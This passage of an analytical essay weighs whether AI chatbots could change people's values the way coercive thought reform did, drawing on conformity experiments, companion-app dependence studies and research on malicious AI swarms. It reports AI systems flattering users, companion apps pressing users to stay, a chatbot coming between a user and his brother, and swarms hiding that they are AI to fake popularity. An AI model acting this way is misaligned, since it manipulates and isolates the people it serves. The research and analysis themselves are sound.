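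Moral judgments can still shift in response to what people believe is an AI. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people judged dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some joined a video call with six people who had agreed in advance to give the same unusual answer, and answered after four of the six had spoken. Others answered after hearing a recorded voice that they believed was an AI. The voice had nearly as much influence as the group when it gave reasons, and less when it did not. The study did not test groups of AIs, and participants answered aloud on the spot, so they may have gone along without changing their minds.

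A unanimous group loses much of its power when one member dissents. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts that people in Asch's experiments went along with an obviously wrong majority about 32 percent of the time, but only 5.5 percent of the time when they had one ally. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found something similar when 348 people made predictions with the help of AI advisers. Participants relied too much on advisers who agreed, and one dissenting adviser reduced the pressure. Brooks found an ally by opening Gemini, but Vincent had none in his cell.

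Participants in most of these experiments knew they were dealing with AI. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of "swarms" that would hide that they are AI. A swarm is a set of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, work toward a common goal and adapt to people's reactions. By posting in many communities, it could make a fringe opinion look popular. Someone who believed independent people ran the accounts would have less reason to resist than Lee and Lee's participants did.

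The paper presents these harms as possibilities. Its main historical example is Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, which had no detectable effect on opinions, and 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of an operation run by hand. That would help if the campaign failed because it was too small or clumsy, but not if the few people who saw most of it already agreed with it.

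### The techniques compared

| Technique | What AI already does | Evidence that it works | Outside power it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | Chatbots answer at any hour, for as long as the user keeps writing. | Individual cases such as Brooks, and trials lasting about a month | None, as long as the user wants to talk |
| Tailored argument | Models out-argue expert debaters in short text chats. | Strong for policy opinions, but most of the effect fades within months, and personal details add little | None for a brief effect; perhaps a way to keep out opposing views for a lasting one |
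| Elicited confession | Users volunteer private information. | Kirk and colleagues measured willingness to disclose, not whether disclosure changes values | Someone who can punish or forgive |
| Loaded language | AI agents spread their own wording in mixed groups. | Chen and colleagues showed this for descriptions of a shape | A large enough share of the group |
| Control of information | Some models echo state media or refuse political questions. | Good evidence about the models' answers, very little about readers | Power to block other sources |
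| Isolation | Some companion apps press users to stay. | About a minute of extra chat | Power to keep friends and family away |
| Unanimous group | Several agents can argue for the same view. | Works better on facts than on values, and one dissenter weakens it | Power to keep dissenters out |
| Rewards and penalties | Chatbots praise users, and some companions act hurt. | Praise helped to convince Brooks, but needy goodbyes made people want to quit | Control of money, work, food or release |
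| Exhaustion | Chatbots are available all night. | Only cases of users who neglected food or sleep, some of whom were already ill | Power to keep an unwilling person awake |
| Confinement | Software helps police choose whom to detain. | In Xinjiang, officials sent thousands of people it had listed to camps | Police, guards and locked doors |
| Threats | Models can write threats, though Poungpeth and colleagues found none in everyday advice. | Role-played restraint made people want to quit | The ability to carry them out |

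In Schein's terms, AI can do some of the changing but little of the unfreezing, the unsettling of a person that comes before it. The camps in Korea could unfreeze prisoners but had too few convinced people to do the changing. A chatbot may not need to unfreeze someone already shaken by a divorce or an illness, but it cannot unfreeze a person who is content and has other things to do.

### Whether dependence could replace confinement

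Confinement mattered mainly because it stopped prisoners from leaving and from hearing anyone who disagreed. A chatbot might have both effects without physical confinement if its users came to depend on it.

There is some evidence that people can become attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, sadness at the end of conversations increased, and faster for the warm versions. The increase came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI.

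Some users of commercial chatbots react much more strongly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, one Japanese user wrote of having "cried all morning", according to *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025). Users of the companion app Replika were "distraught" when it cut back its romantic features, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Someone who feels this way will find it hard to leave, because changing to a rival also means losing a companion that remembers years of conversations.

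Dependence could also reduce how many other voices a person hears. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user who felt sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that those more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person. An assistant that also summarized the news and drafted replies to colleagues would stand between its user and much of the outside world. ChatGPT came between Brooks and his brother in a similar way.

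Each part of this argument has a weakness. Kirk and colleagues gave some of the AIs access to earlier conversations, which made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found them, though four weeks is a short time to build up a shared history. Zhang and colleagues cannot rule out that lonely people turn to AI companions because they already see few friends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

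Many users also leave. Of the 439 people Zhang and colleagues reached again, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using Character.AI. If a quarter of the remaining users left in the second year, 44 percent would have gone after two years. In Barker's study, somewhat over half of the people who joined the Unification Church had left by then. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues started with people who were already users and could not reach 743 of the original 1,182. But it suggests that a companion app keeps people about as well as a demanding religious movement did, and far less well than a prison does.

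The most important difference is that a chatbot can't force someone to continue. Vincent's jailers put the chains back on whenever he stopped cooperating. Dependence on a chatbot works only while the user wants to continue, and a user who has turned against it can delete the app without punishment and easily switch to a rival.

Users who are attached to a chatbot won't necessarily accept whatever it tells them. Users who loved GPT-4o called its successors "cold" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). A company that suddenly gave a companion chatbot new opinions might lose the users who were most attached to the old version. A slow change would be harder to notice, but no experiment has tested whether users would adopt the new opinions.

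Dependence on AI is therefore a partial substitute for confinement, and probably only for a minority of people. Kirk and colleagues surveyed participants before their trial and found that 4 percent used AI daily for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Some of those people may have nobody else to talk to. Most of the others have a relative or colleague who could support their dissent, as a single ally did in Asch's experiments.

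### Adding AI to existing power

*What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2026) compares chatbots to the intelligence officers who recruit spies, and observes that a chatbot can mirror and validate people without tiring. But an officer can also pay or expose a recruit, because he has an agency behind him. AI would be more dangerous if used by someone who already had such power. There is little documentation of such people using AI to change values, so the best guide is what they have done without it.

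A state that runs prisons could use AI to persuade prisoners when it lacks enough convinced cellmates to do so. In the Korean camps, such a system could have argued with every prisoner separately in fluent English and avoided errors such as telling Americans that very few of them owned cars. But the prisoners would have known that it belonged to their captors. *LLMs Trust Their Own* mentions a later version of Asch's experiment in which 58 percent of people conformed publicly under pressure from their own group, but only 8 percent did so when the majority were outsiders. Vincent's cellmates had the advantages of being prisoners like him and seeming sincere, which a machine belonging to his jailers would have lacked.

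Outside prison, a government could block foreign chatbots and offer its own. People might use it without being forced, and trust it because it also helped them with homework and tax forms. This would extend what states already do with textbooks and broadcasting. The German evidence suggests it would work best on children and people who already half agreed. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses Mali and Ethiopia, likewise warns that swarms are a danger where political actors can already organize online influence, though it calls the full capabilities "emerging rather than entrenched".

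Members of the Unification Church had trouble finding anyone they could safely tell about their doubts. A high-control group could give its members a chatbot that seemed safe to talk to but passed every doubt on to the leaders. A controlling partner who could read a woman's chats might discover that she was planning to leave. In both cases AI would mainly improve surveillance, which would help the leader or partner punish disobedience. But fear of punishment produces compliance more reliably than it produces belief.

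Employers can make this kind of software hard to avoid. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, describes a hypothetical nurse who has told her hospital's AI about her exhaustion and her debts. When the hospital offers extra shifts at reduced pay, she asks the same AI whether to take them. She could ignore its advice, but she needs the job and can't easily quit. The hospital would presumably care more about whether she worked the shifts than about what she believed.

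AI can also help people resist those who hold power over them. A woman whose partner has driven away her friends could ask a chatbot whether his rules are normal, and a member of a closed group could ask about its leader's claims. For both, the chatbot might be the only source of a different view they could reach. Whether it helps them depends on who controls the device and can read the conversation, so the person with physical or economic power may also decide whether AI weakens or strengthens their control.

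### Drift that nobody intends

Values could also shift without anyone trying to change them. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had no agenda, but they began with similar wording because they had the same training, and they stuck to it more than people did. In groups where three-quarters of the members were agents, human participants moved toward the agents' way of describing the shape. These groups listed triangles and squares instead of comparing the shape to something like a rabbit.

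Commercial training may have a similar effect on relationships. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Developers often train models on people's reactions to short conversations, but in the trial, first impressions overstated how much people would like a warm model after a month. A company could therefore make its chatbots steadily more intimate just by training them on those reactions.

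People may be less likely to resist this kind of influence because they feel no pressure. Hu knew who at his revolutionary university wanted him to change and came to dislike them, whereas users who gradually pick up a chatbot's habits of thought have no reformer to dislike. If their thinking does change, they may also be the last people to notice.

But thought reform had a doctrine, and a drift without one might have no consistent direction. A sycophantic chatbot tends to push each user further toward what that user already thinks, which would make people differ more from each other. Models also differ in manner. Poungpeth and colleagues found that Qwen3 relied more on affirmation and emotional appeals, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored logic and evidence. In the American experiment on value priorities, three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction, but the shift was gone within the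 hour.

Drift would be hard to measure once nearly everyone used similar chatbots, because researchers would have no comparison group. They could still measure it if developers released new versions at different times in randomly chosen regions, which would allow the kind of comparison that China's staggered textbook reform did.
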